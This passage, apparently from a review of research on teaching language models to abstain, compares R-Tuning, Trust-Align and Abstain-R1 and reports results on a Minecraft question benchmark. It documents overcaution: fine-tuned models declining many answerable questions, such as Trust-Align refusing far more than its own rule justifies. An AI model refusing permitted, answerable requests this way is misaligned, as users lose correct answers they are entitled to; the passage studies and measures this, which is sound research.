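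Labels that ignore documents hurt performance when the model is given one relevant document. R-Tuning lost 7 correct answers per 100 questions without avoiding any errors. The version trained on irrelevant documents lost 22 and avoided one error. The published overall accuracy understates this loss, falling only from 86.3% to 78.7%, because it counts a refusal as correct whenever the model didn't know the answer from memory. The researchers kept those labels for consistency and advise caution in interpreting the refusal scores for this setting.

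The best version therefore depends on how often the search finds a useful document. With ten irrelevant documents, the "irrelevant only" version gives about 10 fewer correct answers than "mixed" and 33 fewer wrong ones. With one relevant document, it gives 18 fewer correct answers and only 5 fewer wrong ones. If a wrong answer is as bad as a correct answer is good, "irrelevant only" is better when fewer than about 65% of questions come with a relevant document. If a wrong answer is three times as bad, "irrelevant only" is better when fewer than about 98% do.

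The combined version declined only 6% of questions with ten irrelevant documents, compared with 42% for "irrelevant only", so it didn't avoid this choice even though it contains examples of both kinds. This may be because adding the "mixed" examples lowered the share of refusals in the training data. The researchers didn't report a version with more refusals to compensate.

### Consulting memory first

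The researchers also tried applying thresholds outside the model. They measured its uncertainty without documents, $U_{\text{memory}}$, and with them, $U_{\text{documents}}$. The first value helps show whether the model can answer from memory, and the difference

$$\Delta U = U_{\text{documents}} - U_{\text{memory}}$$

shows how the documents changed its certainty. The system uses both to decide whether the question is known, and applies a refusal threshold only if it isn't.

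With ten irrelevant documents, this lowered the untrained model's over-refusal from 77% under a single threshold to 28%. For the "irrelevant only" version, over-refusal fell from 46% to 18%, and overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 72.9%. These results are good, but they cover only the case where every document is irrelevant, which is when consulting memory is most likely to help.

### Labels from documents or from the question

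Two other methods, Trust-Align and Abstain-R1, train models to abstain without measuring sampled accuracy at all.

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, present Trust-Align. It labels a question answerable if the retrieved documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. Otherwise the preferred response is a refusal, even if the model could answer correctly without the documents. To make the distinction hard, they paired questions with documents that resembled the relevant ones but lacked the answer. They then trained models by direct preference optimization on 19,000 pairs of responses. They acknowledge that in many applications a model should also use its own knowledge, but they do not address those cases.

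Even on the task it was built for, Trust-Align led the model to decline more answerable questions as well as more unanswerable ones. On ASQA, a set of questions that need longer answers, the published scores imply that Qwen2.5-7B with two worked examples in the prompt declined about 17% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 97% of the answerable ones. After Trust-Align, it declined 62% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 71% of the answerable ones.

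*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to decline questions that lack necessary information and to state what is missing. One example is a request for the value of $x^2 + y$ that doesn't define $y$. The labels come from existing collections of answerable and unanswerable questions, so they are the same for every model. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which are unanswerable.

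Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, a right answer to an answerable problem earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 1 if the model correctly identifies what is missing and 0.3 if it doesn't, while any other response earns 0. Suppose the model puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable at $u$, and its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable at $p$. If $r$ is the reward for a justified refusal, declining has the higher expected reward when

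$$ur - (1-u) > (1-u)p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{u}{1-u} > \frac{1+p}{r}$$

When a problem has an answer, a wrong response earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. A model that is sure the problem has an answer therefore scores higher by attempting it than by declining, even when it has no chance of solving it. Sampled-accuracy labels instead make refusal the training target for such a problem.

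### The test on Minecraft questions

*DeclineCraft*, published in October 2026, tested both methods on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The documents came from the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025. They cover 700 of the questions, and the other 300 concern features documented later, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives. The search returns five passages, and models may also use their own knowledge. A model abstains correctly on one of the 300 only if it acknowledges that it lacks the information, so claiming that copper horse armor doesn't exist counts as a failure.

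The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with the Qwen2.5 model it was made from. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning switched off. The last two columns are estimates from the published figures and count unsupported denials as errors.

| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Correct abstention | Answer accuracy | Correct answers per 1,000 | Errors per 1,000 |
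|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 98% | 35.7% | 49.1% | 344 | 532 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 89.3% | 22.7% | 159 | 178 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 73.1% | 87.7% | 44.9% | 314 | 234 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 96% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 405 | 394 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 42.7% | 89.7% | 24.5% | 172 | 158 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 87.7% | 56.8% | 398 | 190 |

Trust-Align 3B avoids about 1.9 errors for each correct answer it loses, compared with 1.5 if it declined at random. For the 7B model, both figures are about 1.0. Abstain-R1 avoids about ten errors for each correct answer it loses, although some of that comes from its prompt.

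Trust-Align's rule explains only a small part of its refusals. The search returned the passage behind the question for 91% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the rule perfectly should have declined roughly 9% of them, but Trust-Align 3B declined 56%. It also chose poorly which questions to decline. The original model answered 43% of the declined questions correctly, as noted in the first section, which is not far below its accuracy of roughly 57% on the questions that Trust-Align 3B attempted.

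Trust-Align trains a model to rely only on documents, and Abstain-R1 trains one without any documents, so neither method was designed for this test. The results show how well the methods transfer, and a model trained on questions like these might do better.

### A better trade-off or a more cautious model

Correct abstention could rise because a model has become better at recognising what it can't answer, or only because it declines more questions of all kinds. To distinguish the two, *DeclineCraft* compares the fine-tuned models with a trade-off frontier built from 40 configurations of 27 other models. For each rate of attempting answerable questions, the frontier gives the highest correct abstention among configurations that attempt them at that rate or higher.

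Fine-tuning moved the models along this frontier but not beyond it. Abstain-R1 3B matched Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct abstention rate of 87.7%, but it attempted only 73.1% of the answerable questions, compared with Gemini's 78.7%. The Trust-Align models had slightly higher correct abstention rates than any of the 40 configurations, by less than the margin of error, but attempted far fewer questions than any of them. A developer could do as well by randomly discarding Gemini's answers. Doing this until Gemini attempted 43.6% of the answerable questions, the same share as Trust-Align 3B, would raise its correct abstention rate to about 93%.

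A prompt can also make a model decline more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. In a separate experiment, *DeclineCraft* gave models one passage per question and told them to answer only from it. They declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under the usual prompt. Much of that increase was unavoidable, because the passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions.

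Adding five retrieved passages, by contrast, improved both rates. Across the 40 configurations, average correct abstention rose from 17.1% to 56.4%, and attempts on answerable questions rose from 90.6% to 97.3%. Letting models request more passages then lowered correct abstention to 46.4% and raised attempts slightly, to 97.9%.

The frontier doesn't show whether training improved a particular model, because its points come from different systems. A small model could improve a lot and still only match a larger one. Abstain-R1 looks better in the fairer comparison with its original model under the same prompt. With Abstain-R1's prompt template, the original 3B model reached 75.7% correct abstention while attempting 75.9% of the answerable questions. Fine-tuning raised correct abstention by 12 points and reduced attempts at answerable questions by 2.8 points.

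Some of that gain could come from extra caution. The original model gained 75.7 points of correct abstention and lost 24.1 points of attempts, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. Under the falling-returns limit applied earlier to Yang and colleagues' results, extra caution alone could raise its correct abstention to at most 84.5% at Abstain-R1's attempt rate. Abstain-R1's 87.7% is above this limit, though with 300 unanswerable questions the difference could be chance. Since the limit is generous, Abstain-R1 probably became better at choosing which questions to decline.

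A direct test would rank the original model's answers by confidence and vary the threshold to trace its full trade-off curve. The fine-tuned model is better only if it lies above that curve at the same attempt rate. *DeclineCraft* doesn't report such curves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for R-Tuning without documents and found that R-Tuning did worse.

### What carries over to answering from memory

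*DeclineCraft* provides little evidence about thresholds on sampled accuracy, because neither method it tested uses them. A model trained on Trust-Align's labels learns to predict whether a document contains an answer, and one trained on Abstain-R1's labels learns to predict whether a question is answerable. Either model could do its task well without being able to predict which facts it can recall.

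The Qwen experiment is more relevant, since its labels do come from the model's own answers and it includes a test without documents. In that test, R-Tuning lost 8 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 8 errors, fewer than the 11 or 12 it would have avoided by declining at random. Training with irrelevant documents avoided as many errors without losing any correct answers. Irrelevant passages may therefore be worth adding to the training prompts even for a model that will answer from memory. But the experiment covered only one model and what seem to be about 300 questions, and the researchers didn't test whether the passages themselves or the lower refusal rate caused the improvement.
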